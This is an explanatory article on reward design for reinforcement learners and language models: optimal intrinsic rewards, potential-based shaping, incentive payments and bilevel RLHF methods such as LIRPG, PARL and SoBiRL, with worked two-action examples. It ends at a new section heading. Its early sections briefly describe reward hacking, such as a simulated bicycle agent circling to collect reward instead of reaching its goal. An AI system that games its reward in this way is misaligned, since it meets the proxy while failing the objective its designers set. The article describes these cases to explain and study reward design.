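# Learning rewards that steer another learner: intrinsic rewards, incentive functions and adaptive reward models for language models

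## What does it mean to steer a learner through its reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, called the reward. Over many rounds, it comes to favour the actions that brought more reward. Whoever sets the reward can therefore influence what the agent ends up doing, and often has no other way to influence it. A ride-sharing platform cannot order its passengers to book early, and a developer cannot write out the right reply to every question a chatbot will get, but both can choose what to reward.

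The principal is the person or program that sets the agent's reward, and it chooses that reward to advance an objective. The obvious choice is to use the objective itself as the reward. Sometimes a different reward serves the objective better, and an algorithm can search for that reward or learn it.

### From reward to behaviour

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It is usually a neural network with adjustable weights $\theta$, and

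$$\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The return is the total reward from step $t$ onward, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t=\sum_{i=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,i-t}\,r_i$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for a little over a third as much as an immediate one.

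Policy-gradient methods raise the expected return by nudging the weights after each action. In the basic form that Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, build on, the update is

$$\theta'=\theta+\alpha\,G_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

The gradient term is the direction to move the weights to make the action just taken more likely. The return sets how far they move, and $\alpha$ is a fixed step size. Actions followed by high returns become more likely, and the rest become less likely. The principal's objective does not appear in this formula, so it can affect the agent only through the rewards that make up $G_t$.

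### Reward models and reward hacking

A video game comes with a score that can serve as the reward. Nothing comparable exists for "a helpful answer", so developers of language models learn a score from judgments. People, or other models, compare pairs of outputs and pick the better one. The developers then fit a reward model, a network $r_\phi$ that gives each output a number, so that the numbers predict the choices. The usual link between the two is the Bradley–Terry formula:

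$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{e^{r_\phi(A)}}{e^{r_\phi(A)}+e^{r_\phi(B)}}$$

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. In its fuller form, developers then collect new comparisons on the changed outputs, refit the reward model and repeat the process. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) formulates preference-based training as one problem nested inside another. Each setting of the reward network leads to a trained policy, and the comparisons used to improve the network come from that policy's behaviour. Changing the reward therefore changes the data used to learn the next reward.

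A reward model is a stand-in for what its makers want. According to *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), the designer's preferences are too complex to specify exactly, so the agent optimises a proxy that only approximates them. Reward hacking means scoring well on the reward while failing the objective it stands for, and it predates language models. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, rewarding it for riding towards the goal but not penalising it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, as Klassen (2016) recounts in lecture slides on reward shaping.

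### A limited agent can do better on a different reward

Reward hacking makes any gap between reward and objective look like a defect. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether a gap could be an advantage. Their model was evolution. Natural selection judges an animal by its reproductive success, yet the animal finds eating, playing and exploring rewarding in themselves. They accordingly kept two functions apart, a fitness function $F$ that scores an agent's whole life and a reward function $r$ that the agent learns from. The optimal reward is then

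$$r_{\text{opt}}=\arg\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\;\mathbb E_{E\sim P}\;\mathbb E_{h\sim\langle A(r),E\rangle}\big[F(h)\big]$$

The best reward is the $r$ in the candidate set $\mathcal R$ with the highest average score under $F$, the principal's objective. To score a reward, we draw an environment $E$ from $P$, the range in which the agent has to cope, let agent $A$ act there while learning from $r$, and apply $F$ to the resulting history $h$. Because $\mathcal R$ includes the reward that translates $F$ most directly, the best reward never does worse on average than that one.

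A learner can do far better at a task when its reward includes more than success at that task. Singh and colleagues simulated a bird foraging on a three-by-three grid of dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird sees a worm only when standing on it. It plans with a model learned from experience, but the model treats what the bird currently sees as the complete state of the world, so it predicts worms wherever the bird has found them before. Over 10,000 steps, averaged across 200 sampled environments, a bird rewarded only for eating got stuck and ate 1.1 worms, while a bird moving at random ate 60.5. With the best reward the search found, the bird ate 408.7. That reward put a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on actions the bird had not recently taken from the same position, which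 kept it moving through the corridors.

Another of their experiments shows how the search deals with hacking. The agent could open boxes that held food, and in one condition no food appeared for the first half of its life. The best of 54,000 candidate rewards made opening a box mildly attractive, so the agent had mastered the boxes by the time food arrived. Some other candidates led the agent to keep the boxes open even more of the time, but it did not stop to eat. These candidates scored lower because the search counted only the food eaten.

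Both worlds are tiny. The experimenters built the flaw into the bird, and they picked the exploration term because they expected exploration to help. The results prove that the effect exists and can be very large, but not how often it arises in practice. The altered reward makes up for something the agent cannot do, which is still a convincing explanation of the effect. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argued for this explanation in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*. Bratman, Singh and colleagues, in *Strong Mitigation*, distinguish the objective reward, which evaluates the agent's behaviour, from the reward built into the agent, which guides it.

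Trying out thousands of rewards one by one does not scale. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) introduced the first method that does, a gradient method for planning agents. A planner turns a reward into behaviour by a fixed procedure, so the reward's parameters are in effect parameters of the policy. The method computes how the objective changes with the policy and how the policy changes with the reward, multiplies the two, and adjusts the reward while the agent is running. In a version of the foraging world where the agent could see the worm, food was never more than six steps away. A planner that looked six steps ahead gained nothing from a changed reward, but planners with a shorter horizon gained a lot. This method learned only the planner's own reward. Agents that are themselves learning need a further step, which Zheng and colleagues supplied in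 2018.

The word "intrinsic" has two meanings in this literature. Psychologists call an activity intrinsically motivated when a person or animal does it for its own sake, and Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, apply that sense to reward signals such as curiosity. They find that intrinsic and extrinsic lie on a continuum. Zheng and colleagues use the word for a learned function that a designer adds to the task's reward. Here, intrinsic reward has the broader, practical sense of an added reward, computed by a designed or learned function, that serves only to change what the agent learns. Extrinsic reward is the reward that the task or environment supplies.

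### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

Reward shaping means adding terms to a reward. The bicycle is an example of how this can go wrong, and there is a simple numerical version in Klassen's slides. Each step has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. To guide the agent, the designer adds 3 for each step towards the goal. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. Without discounting, repeating this forever gives more total reward than reaching the goal.

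Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found the form of bonus that avoids this. The designer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to every state, and pays the change in potential on each move from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s,a,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

A step forward still earns the extra 3, but a step back now loses 3, so the loop's total reward is $-2$, as it was before the designer added a bonus. In the general proof, the potential an agent gains on entering a state cancels the potential it loses on leaving, so the discounted bonuses along any path sum to $-\Phi(s_0)$, the negative of the starting state's potential. This adds the same constant to every policy's return, so their ranking doesn't change. Conversely, a bonus of any other form may change the best policy unless one knows more about the environment.

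*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) sets out the conditions for this guarantee. The potential must be bounded and stay fixed during learning, and in tasks that end, it should be zero at the end. A later theorem by Devlin and Kudenko (2012) allows the potential to change, provided the shaping reward for each step uses the old state's potential when the learner leaves it and the new state's potential when the learner arrives. Neither result applies to RLHF, because the reward model replaces the task's reward, so there is no separate original reward whose best policy could be preserved.

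Shaping can make learning much faster. For simple learners that keep a table of values, it amounts to starting the table with better guesses, which experience gradually overwrites. But shaping could not have helped the foraging bird, because the bird's planner already acted optimally on its faulty model and a shaping bonus leaves the best policy unchanged.

### A bonus that changes the best policy

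Many principals want the opposite of that guarantee. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, C and D. Without intervention, C gives the agent a reward of 0 and D gives it 1, so the agent learns to choose D. The principal gains 3 whenever the agent picks C and nothing when it picks D. Now the principal adds a bonus $b$ to the agent's reward each time it picks C.

| Bonus on C | Agent's reward for C | Agent's reward for D | Agent learns | Principal keeps, if the bonus is free | Principal keeps, if it pays the bonus |
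|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | D | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | D | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | C | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 | C | 3 | 0.5 |
| 3.5 | 3.5 | 1 | C | 3 | −0.5 |

Any bonus $b$ above 1 makes the agent prefer C. If the bonus is only a number in the training code, the principal keeps its full gain of 3. If the bonus comes out of the principal's own gains, as when one agent transfers reward to another, the principal keeps $3-b$, which is just under 2 when $b$ is just above 1. The switch to C also creates a total gain of 2, because the principal gains 3 and the agent loses 1. If D gave the agent over 3 more than C, the principal would have to transfer more than it gained, so the transfer would not be worthwhile.

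The bonus also has to last. If the principal adds 2 to the reward for C only until the agent switches, D is then better by 1 again, and an agent that is still learning drifts back to it. A potential-based bonus fails for a related reason. If the principal assigns a high potential to the state "has just played C", the agent gains that potential on entering the state and loses it on leaving, so it still prefers D.

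### The bilevel problem

The principal's choice has two levels. It picks a reward, the agent learns in response, and only the resulting behaviour counts. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) makes the same point about training a problem-solving agent alongside an auditor: the principal cares about the behaviour that the rewards induce and has no direct interest in the rewards. Wei, Han and Fu (2026), in *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems*, give a version with payments to several independent agents:

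$$\max_{x,\,\theta}\;V_P(\pi_\theta)-w\,C(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta_i\in\arg\max_{\theta_i'}V_i(\pi_{\theta_i'};x_i)\;\text{ for every agent }i$$

Under the payment scheme $x$, agent $i$ receives a non-negative payment $x_i(s,a)$ on top of its ordinary reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. $V_i$ is agent $i$'s expected return from its ordinary reward and the payments combined, so the constraint requires each agent's policy, with weights $\theta_i$, to be a best response to the payments. $V_P$ is the principal's expected return, by its own objective, from the joint behaviour $\pi_\theta$ of all the agents. $C(x)$ is the cost of the scheme, and $w$ is the weight on that cost. In the two-action example there is one agent and one state, $x$ is the bonus $b$ on C, and $w$ is zero when the bonus is free.

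This differs from the optimal reward problem in its assumptions about the agent. Singh and colleagues let the agent respond as it actually does, and a different reward helps because those responses are flawed. Wei and colleagues assume an agent that responds perfectly but already has its own reward. The agent choosing between C and D prefers D because D gives it more reward, so a smarter agent would make the same choice sooner. It has no limitation that a different reward could correct.

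An agent that responds perfectly is indifferent between the two actions when the bonus is exactly 1. Wei and colleagues assume that agents break such ties in the principal's favour, which gives what game theorists call a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. A bonus of 1 is then enough, and the principal keeps 2. If agents break ties against the principal, a bonus of 1 fails to get the action the principal wants. There is then no optimal bonus, because any bonus above 1 could be slightly lower and still work.

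A policy-gradient learner instead changes its behavior gradually. If it picks C with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, where $\theta$ is its only weight, the slope of its expected reward with respect to $\theta$ is $p(1-p)(b-1)$. At $b=1$ the slope is zero, so on average $\theta$ doesn't change. At $b=1.01$ the learner moves towards C, but at a hundredth of the speed it would have at $b=2$ for the same $p$. The smallest bonus that works on a perfect responder can therefore take a very long time to work on an agent that has to learn.

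## How is a reward learned by looking through the agent's learning?

A reward can be a neural network with thousands of parameters, too many to test one at a time. The meta-gradient gives the effect of all of them at once. It is the derivative of the principal's objective with respect to the reward's parameters, taken through the agent's learning.

Researchers use two methods to compute how a change in the reward would change the agent's policy. Unrolling writes out a learning step as a formula and differentiates it to predict how the policy would change after that step. This takes little compute but misses effects that appear later in training. Implicit differentiation assumes that the agent has finished learning and calculates how its final policy would change. It requires learning to settle on a policy that varies smoothly with the reward, which often doesn't happen in reinforcement learning.

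### Unrolling one learning step

The method that Zheng and colleagues devised for agents that learn is called LIRPG, short for "learning intrinsic rewards for policy gradient". The agent trains on the sum

$$r^{ex}+\lambda\,r^{in}_\eta(s,a)$$

Here $r^{ex}$ is the extrinsic reward, $r^{in}_\eta$ is an intrinsic reward computed by a network with parameters $\eta$, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the intrinsic reward. The principal's objective, $J^{ex}$, is the expected extrinsic return alone. In each round, the algorithm first updates the policy to raise the weighted sum of extrinsic and intrinsic rewards, then updates the reward network to raise $J^{ex}$.

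The policy update is the ordinary policy gradient, with the return $G_t^{ex+in}$ computed from the sum:

$$\theta'=\theta+\alpha\,G_t^{ex+in}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

The reward parameters $\eta$ affect the principal's objective only by changing the new weights $\theta'$. The chain rule therefore splits the meta-gradient into two factors:

$$\nabla_\eta J^{ex}=\nabla_{\theta'}J^{ex}\;\nabla_\eta\theta'$$

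The second factor comes from differentiating the policy update. The algorithm treats the old weights $\theta$ as fixed, and the extrinsic rewards do not depend on $\eta$, so only the intrinsic part of the return is left:

$$\nabla_\eta\theta'=\alpha\lambda\sum_{i=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,i-t}\,\nabla_\eta r^{in}_\eta(s_i,a_i)\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

The old weights did in fact depend on earlier versions of the reward. Holding them fixed is what limits the method to one step.

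The first factor is another policy gradient, this time for the extrinsic return and at the new weights:

$$\nabla_{\theta'}J^{ex}\approx G_t^{ex}\,\nabla_{\theta'}\log\pi_{\theta'}(a_t\mid s_t)$$

This formula calls for an episode played with the new policy, which would double the amount of experience needed. Zheng and colleagues reuse the old episode with importance weighting. If the new policy would take a recorded action twice as often as the old one did, that action counts twice. Multiplying by the ratio $\pi_{\theta'}/\pi_\theta$ cancels the logarithm's denominator:

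$$\nabla_{\theta'}J^{ex}\approx G_t^{ex}\,\frac{\nabla_{\theta'}\pi_{\theta'}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

The ratio corrects for the choice of action at step $t$ but not for the chance of reaching state $s_t$, so the estimate is reliable only while the two policies stay close. The algorithm multiplies the two factors and moves $\eta$ in the resulting direction with step size $\beta$. In effect, it raises the intrinsic reward for behaviour that, if reinforced, would move the policy towards a higher extrinsic return.

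The agent that chooses between C and D makes a small worked example. The only reward parameter is the bonus $b$ on C. If the agent currently picks C with probability $p$, its average learning step is $\theta'=\theta+\alpha\,p(1-p)(b-1)$. If the bonus is free, the principal's expected gain after the step is $3p'$, where $p'$ is the new probability of C, and

$$\frac{d(3p')}{db}=3\,p'(1-p')\cdot\alpha\,p(1-p)$$

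With $p=\tfrac12$, $\alpha=0.1$ and no bonus yet, this comes to about 0.019. It is positive, so the principal raises the bonus. It stays positive at every later value of $b$, so a principal with no penalty on the bonus keeps raising it indefinitely. LIRPG avoids runaway rewards by squashing the intrinsic reward into the range from −1 to 1.

### How well the one-step method works

Zheng and colleagues added LIRPG to A2C, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, and trained agents on 15 Atari games, with five runs of 50 million steps per game. Agents with the learned reward beat plain A2C on all 15 games, and on nine the improvement exceeded ten percent on a scale normalised by human scores. The learned reward also beat a much cruder intrinsic reward, a constant bonus for every step the agent stays alive, on every game except SpaceInvaders and Asterix.

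The Atari comparison gives LIRPG an advantage, though. For each game, Zheng and colleagues searched over six values of $\lambda$ and four values of a second setting and plotted the best results. They ran plain A2C with its default settings and tuned the constant bonus on only two games. The best of many configurations tends to look good partly by luck, so some of the smaller gains may not be real. They also chose games on which A2C was already competent but still had room to improve.

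Their second set of tests is more convincing because they did not tune the method separately for each task. The tasks used five robots in the Mujoco physics simulator, trained with PPO, another standard algorithm. To make learning harder, the experimenters withheld the reward and gave the agent the accumulated sum every 20 steps. An intrinsic reward is available at every step, so it can guide the agent in between. Over ten runs of a million steps each, the learned reward clearly helped four of the robots and hurt the fifth, a four-legged one called Ant.

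They then trained the policy on the intrinsic reward alone, while the algorithm still adjusted that reward to raise the extrinsic return. The agents did about as well as with both rewards on three of the five tasks, worse on Hopper and better on HalfCheetah. A constant bonus for staying alive could not have produced these results, because it doesn't reward moving forward. A principal can therefore teach a task through a learned reward even when the agent never trains on the task's own reward.

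### A separate reward for each member of a team

When several agents share one team reward, every member gets the same number whether it helped or stood idle. This makes it hard for any of them to learn what it should do differently. Du, Han and colleagues (2019), in *LIIR*, addressed the problem by giving each agent its own learned intrinsic reward. Agent $i$ updates its policy weights $\theta_i$ using the team reward plus its intrinsic reward, which has parameters $\eta_i$. The outer objective is still the team's expected return $J^{team}$:

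$$\nabla_{\eta_i}J^{team}=\nabla_{\theta_i'}J^{team}\;\nabla_{\eta_i}\theta_i'$$

This method applies the LIRPG chain rule to each agent's own intrinsic reward. One unit may get a higher reward for attacking while another gets a higher reward for retreating, and the algorithm keeps each reward only to the extent that it raises the team's return. The intrinsic rewards are needed only in training because the trained agents act using only their policies.

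Du and colleagues tested LIIR on small battles in the video game StarCraft II, with a separate agent controlling each unit. It generally won more often than established team-learning methods such as COMA and QMIX. The agents on such a team have no separate objectives, so the designer can change their rewards freely. In LIO, a later method, agents with separate objectives use the same one-step chain rule to reward each other.

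### Differentiating the end of training

One learning step says little about where training will end. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, start from the end instead. Let $V(\eta,\theta)$ be the agent's expected return when the reward has parameters $\eta$ and the policy has weights $\theta$, and let $\theta^*(\eta)$ be the best weights for that reward. At the top of a smooth hill the slope is zero, so

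$$\nabla_\theta V(\eta,\theta^*(\eta))=0$$

This holds for every $\eta$. If the reward changes slightly, the best weights must move in a way that keeps the slope at zero. Differentiating both sides with respect to $\eta$ gives

$$\nabla^2_{\eta\theta}V+\nabla_\eta\theta^*\;\nabla^2_\theta V=0$$

and therefore

$$\nabla_\eta\theta^*=-\,\nabla^2_{\eta\theta}V\,\big[\nabla^2_\theta V\big]^{-1}$$

The term $\nabla^2_{\eta\theta}V$ measures how much a change in the reward tilts the hill at its old peak. The Hessian, $\nabla^2_\theta V$, measures how sharply the hill curves there. The same tilt moves the peak much further when the peak is broad than when it is sharp. The formula does not depend on how the agent reached the peak, so it does not matter which learning algorithm the agent used.

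The two-action agent needs one change before the formula applies to it. Suppose it maximises its expected reward plus $\tau H(p)$, where $H$ is the entropy of its choice and $\tau$ is a small coefficient. Researchers widely use this addition, called entropy regularisation, to keep agents exploring. The agent's best weight is then $\theta^*=(b-1)/\tau$. At that weight the tilt is $p(1-p)$ and the curvature is $-\tau p(1-p)$, so the formula gives $d\theta^*/db=1/\tau$, the same result as differentiating $\theta^*$ directly.

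### The data that judge a reward depend on the reward

PARL covers any principal that judges a reward by the behaviour it produces. Chakraborty and colleagues give as examples a designer who positions a robot's workbench to save energy and a government that sets tax rates for households. Their main application is RLHF, where people compare pairs of trajectories (recorded sequences of states and actions).

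In RLHF, the reward model shapes the policy that generates these pairs. Write $h$ for a labelled pair and $U_\eta(h)$ for the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gives to the person's answer. The outer objective is the average of $U_\eta(h)$ over the pairs that the finished policy generates. Its derivative has two terms, because $\eta$ appears in two places:

$$\nabla_\eta G=\mathbb E\big[\nabla_\eta U_\eta(h)\big]+\mathbb E\big[U_\eta(h)\,\nabla_\eta\log P(h;\theta^*(\eta))\big]$$

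The first term improves the model's predictions on the pairs already collected. Standard RLHF uses only this term, because it treats the data as fixed each time it refits the reward model. The second term accounts for how changing the reward changes the data. Suppose a robot is learning to open a door and its early attempts only wave an arm near the handle. A reward model can rank those attempts well and still be useless once the robot starts pulling on the handle. To compute the second term, the principal has to know how the finished policy responds to the reward, which the implicit gradient provides.

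The second term also favours rewards whose policies generate pairs that the model already predicts well. This is a drawback because a principal wants accurate predictions about good behaviour, but the objective also improves if the agent's behaviour merely becomes easier to rank.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested their algorithm, A-PARL, on a simulated walking robot and on a robot arm that opens a door or presses a button. The preferences came from simulated teachers, who compared trajectories by the true reward, with some mistakes and short-sightedness deliberately added. They compared A-PARL with PEBBLE, which alternates between fitting the reward and training the policy, and with PEBBLE plus SURF, an add-on that makes further use of unlabelled data. A-PARL performed nearly as well as an agent trained on the true reward, and needed up to 63% fewer samples than the other methods. After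 half a million steps, the arm trained with A-PARL could open the door, while the arm trained with PEBBLE got stuck.

The 63% is the best case, averaged over five runs. Chakraborty and colleagues limited how much extra data SURF could use, and they say that more data would probably have improved its results. It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the implicit gradient. Their convergence proof assumes exact derivatives, but the experiments also used first-order approximations that need less computation. The results support accounting for the changing data, but they are weaker evidence for the particular formula.

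### What the implicit gradient demands

PARL's derivation requires a single best policy for each reward and a Hessian with no eigenvalue near zero, since otherwise the Hessian's inverse does not exist or is very large. Without entropy regularisation, even the two-action agent fails both conditions. If $b$ is above 1, the agent does better the more often it picks C, so its weight $\theta$ grows without limit and the Hessian shrinks towards zero. If $b$ is 1, every policy is equally good and the Hessian is zero everywhere.

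Chakraborty and colleagues argue that common policy classes satisfy the Hessian condition, but their formula for the Hessian is incomplete. It averages the second derivatives of the policy's log-probabilities, weighted by reward, and leaves out the products of first derivatives that also appear in the second derivative of an expected return. When $b=1$, for example, both actions give a reward of 1, so the expected return is 1 whatever the agent does and its second derivative is zero. Their formula instead gives $-p(1-p)$, which looks invertible.

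The Hessian's size is also an obstacle, since a policy network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries. Programs can avoid storing the matrix by solving the equations iteratively, but each iteration needs second derivatives estimated from noisy experience. PARL also has to approximate the finished policy, so it runs a fixed number of learning steps between reward updates. The agent is then not quite at the optimum that the formula assumes.

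### Replacing the optimum with a penalty

Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, object that the implicit gradient is not well defined for reinforcement learning in general, because expected return is not a concave function of the policy. Their method never differentiates the agent's best response. The principal adjusts the reward and a trial policy together, and loses points if the trial policy is not the agent's best response:

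$$\max_{\eta,\,\theta}\;J(\eta,\theta)-\kappa\Big(\max_{\theta'}V(\eta,\theta')-V(\eta,\theta)\Big)$$

$J$ is the principal's objective, and the bracket is the return that the agent gives up by following the trial policy. The weight $\kappa$ sets the penalty on that shortfall. If $\kappa$ is too small, the principal can score higher by assuming behaviour that the agent would never choose. In the two-action example with a bonus the principal pays for, it could offer no bonus and assume that the agent picks C anyway. The principal would gain 3 and the agent's shortfall would be 1, for a score of $3-\kappa$. Paying a bonus of 1, which does lead the agent to pick C, scores 2, so the false assumption scores higher whenever $\kappa$ is below 1. For any larger $\kappa$, the best score comes from a bonus of 1 and an agent that picks C, which is the correct answer.

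In general no one knows the right threshold in advance. Shen and colleagues prove that making $\kappa$ proportional to $1/\delta$ is enough to keep the agent's shortfall below $\delta$. With a second penalty, based on the values of individual actions, $\kappa$ needs to grow only with $1/\sqrt\delta$, but the agent must be regularised. A large $\kappa$ also forces the principal to take smaller steps.

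The gradient of the penalty is simple. At the agent's optimum, a small change in the policy has no first-order effect on its return. So when the reward changes, the best achievable return changes as if the policy had stayed the same:

$$\nabla_\eta\max_{\theta'}V(\eta,\theta')=\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\nabla_\eta r_\eta(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The gradient of the whole bracket is this quantity minus the same sum averaged over the trial policy's trajectories. The principal needs first derivatives of the reward and trajectories from the two policies, but no Hessian. However, it must train an agent nearly to its optimum before each update.

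In tests on Atari games with labels generated from the true score, the penalty method did better than standard RLHF on BeamRider and MsPacman. On Seaquest the two performed equally well by the end of training, although standard RLHF was less stable during it. Shen and colleagues also compared the penalty method with a meta-gradient method on five randomly generated games. Each game had two competing players and ten states, and the designer could add up to 0.2 to the players' reward at each step. Both methods brought the players close to an equilibrium, but the penalty method found one that was better for the designer. This is one of the few direct comparisons between the two approaches, and it is far too small to show which is better.

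### Using the shape of a regularised policy

Entropy regularisation gives the agent a unique best policy, and it also gives that policy a known form. In each state, the agent picks actions with probability proportional to $e^{Q^*(s,a)/\tau}$, where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the best expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Differentiating this expression shows how the finished policy responds to the reward:

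$$\nabla_\eta\log\pi^*(a\mid s)=\frac1\tau\Big(\nabla_\eta Q^*(s,a)-\nabla_\eta V^*(s)\Big)$$

$V^*(s)$ is the best expected return from state $s$ before the agent has chosen an action. Both derivatives on the right are expected sums of $\nabla_\eta r_\eta$ along the agent's trajectories, for the same reason as in the penalty method. A change in the reward makes an action more likely if it adds more to the expected return after that action than to the agent's average return from that state. In the two-action example, raising $b$ by a small amount adds that amount to the return after C and $p$ times that amount to the average, so the right-hand side is $(1-p)/\tau$. This matches the result from the implicit formula but doesn't require a Hessian or a matrix inverse.

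*Contextual Bilevel Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Alignment* (Thoma, Pasztor and colleagues, 2024) uses this identity to steer agents when the principal sees only their trajectories, not their training. If the agent's policy is within $\delta$ of its optimum, the error in the gradient grows in proportion to $\delta$, whatever algorithm the agent used. The principal must know $\tau$, and the agent must behave like an entropy-regularised learner.

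Thoma and colleagues tested the method, HPGD, in a grid of four rooms. The agent wanted to reach one of two goals, and the principal wanted it to pass through a marked cell on the way. The principal could place penalties on cells, but doing so counted against it. For one goal, the shortest route already ran through the right room. For the other, the principal had to block a corridor completely. With one choice of settings, HPGD learned to block the corridor and scored 0.91, while a method that computed the exact gradient used only light penalties and scored 0.58. Thoma and colleagues chose those settings to show that noisy gradients can escape a poor local solution. Across the nine settings they tried, the exact method had the higher average in five and HPGD in two.

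If the principal can also control the agent's training, it can save much computation by usually stopping early. Thoma and colleagues write the gradient after long training as a rough early estimate plus a series of corrections. They compute only one correction, picked at random with later ones less likely, and divide it by its probability of being picked. On average, this gives the same gradient as training to the end. For a gradient error of order $2^{-K/2}$, it reduces the expected number of training steps from order $K2^K$ to order $K^2$, but makes the estimate noisier.

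In *Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity*, Yang, Gao and Yuan (2025) apply the same identity to preference learning. Their algorithm, SoBiRL, learned from 3,000 pairs of trajectories in each of six tasks. It scored higher than standard RLHF and the penalty method in all six, and higher than HPGD in five. On BeamRider, for example, it averaged 8,460 points, against 7,504 for HPGD, 6,798 for the penalty method and 6,125 for standard RLHF. On the Walker2d robot, it reached only about two-thirds of the score of an agent trained on the true reward, so Yang and colleagues are generous in describing it as on a par with that agent.

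A reward model can train a good policy even if it predicts people's preferences poorly. On BeamRider, the reward model from standard RLHF predicted preferences correctly about 85% of the time. SoBiRL's reward model was right about 54% of the time, barely better than guessing, yet it trained the better player. Yang and colleagues explain that the second term of the gradient steers the search toward rewards that produce better policies, at the expense of matching the labels. But matching the labels was the outer objective, so the method's derivation does not explain why it did well on the true score. Some of the gap in accuracy may come from harder comparisons, since two strong attempts are more difficult to rank than a strong and a weak one.

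### When several responses are equally good

Regularisation removes ties by changing the agent, so a principal that faces an unregularised agent still has to deal with them. The penalty method can handle several best policies only if they all give the same gradient. At a bonus of exactly 1 they do not, because an agent that always picks C would gain the full amount of any increase in the bonus, while an equally good agent that always picks D would gain nothing.

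Wei and colleagues allow for several best responses. They turn the agents' optimality into a constraint, so that the sum of the agents' returns must equal the highest sum they could achieve under the current payments. Let $q$ be the actual sum minus the highest possible one, which is never above zero, and let $f$ be the principal's objective. The algorithm moves the payments and the policies together in the direction $\nabla f+\kappa\nabla q$, and recomputes the weight at every step:

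$$\kappa=\max\left(\rho-\frac{\langle\nabla f,\nabla q\rangle}{\|\nabla q\|^2},\;0\right)$$

Here $\rho$ is a positive constant. When improving $f$ would make the agents' policies worse for them, $\langle\nabla f,\nabla q\rangle$ is negative and the weight goes up. Substituting the formula into the direction of movement shows that $q$ rises at a rate of at least $\rho\|\nabla q\|^2$, so the principal does not have to guess a penalty weight in advance. Wei and colleagues prove that the method converges to a stationary point, where no small change improves the objective, and they confirm this in a gridworld with random movement. The method assumes that when several policies are equally good for the agents, they choose the one the principal prefers.

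### Cost, bias and short-sightedness

The methods differ most in how much the agent must learn before the principal can update the reward. The rates in the last column, from Yang and colleagues, show how fast the number of reward updates needed to bring the average squared gradient below $\epsilon$ grows as $\epsilon$ shrinks.

| Method | Agent's training between reward updates | Derivatives needed | Main source of error | Reward updates |
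|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIRPG (Zheng and colleagues) | One step | First derivatives of policy and reward | Ignores all later learning | No guarantee |
| A-PARL (Chakraborty and colleagues) | Many steps | First and second derivatives of the agent's return | Unfinished training, unstable inverse | $1/\epsilon$ |
| Penalty (Shen and colleagues) | Nearly to the optimum | First only | Penalty weight too small | $\kappa/\epsilon$ |
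| HPGD (Thoma and colleagues) | Nearly to the optimum, by any algorithm | First only, from sampled trajectories | Sampling noise, unfinished training | $1/\epsilon^2$ |
| SoBiRL (Yang and colleagues) | Nearly to the optimum | First only | Unfinished training | $1/\epsilon$ |

HPGD's rate looks worse partly because it allows for sampling noise, while the other rates assume exact averages. When Yang and colleagues allow for noise in their own method, its rate becomes roughly $1/\epsilon^{1.5}$.

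LIRPG needs by far the least training, because the reward and the policy learn from the same experience in a single run. In the Atari experiments, each update used only five steps from each of 16 parallel copies of the game. But its meta-gradient accounts for only one learning step, which matters most when the principal pays for the bonus. For example, if the two-action agent starts at $p=\tfrac12$ with no bonus, and the principal keeps $3-b$ each time the agent picks C, the one-step meta-gradient is about −0.475 at a learning rate of 0.1. It is negative because the principal pays the bonus immediately, while a single learning step barely changes the agent's behaviour. A principal that followed this gradient would offer nothing, yet a lasting bonus of 2 would eventually earn it about 1 per round. Unrolling more learning steps corrects the mistake. If the principal judges the bonus by the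 policy at the end of the unrolled steps, the gradient becomes positive after a little over 20 steps, though the program then has to differentiate through all of them.

The implicit gradient has the right sign from the start, but it can be so small that it is almost useless. With $\tau=0.1$ and no bonus, the finished agent picks C about once in 22,000 choices, and the gradient is only about 0.0013. A principal that followed it for long enough would reach a bonus of about 1.28 and keep about 1.62 per round. With a smaller $\tau$, the agent behaves more like a perfect responder, and the gradient at zero bonus is even smaller. In the limit, the agent ignores every bonus below 1 and accepts every bonus above it, so the gradient at zero bonus is zero and the principal can't tell from it that a larger bonus would work.

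## How does one learner learn to reward another?

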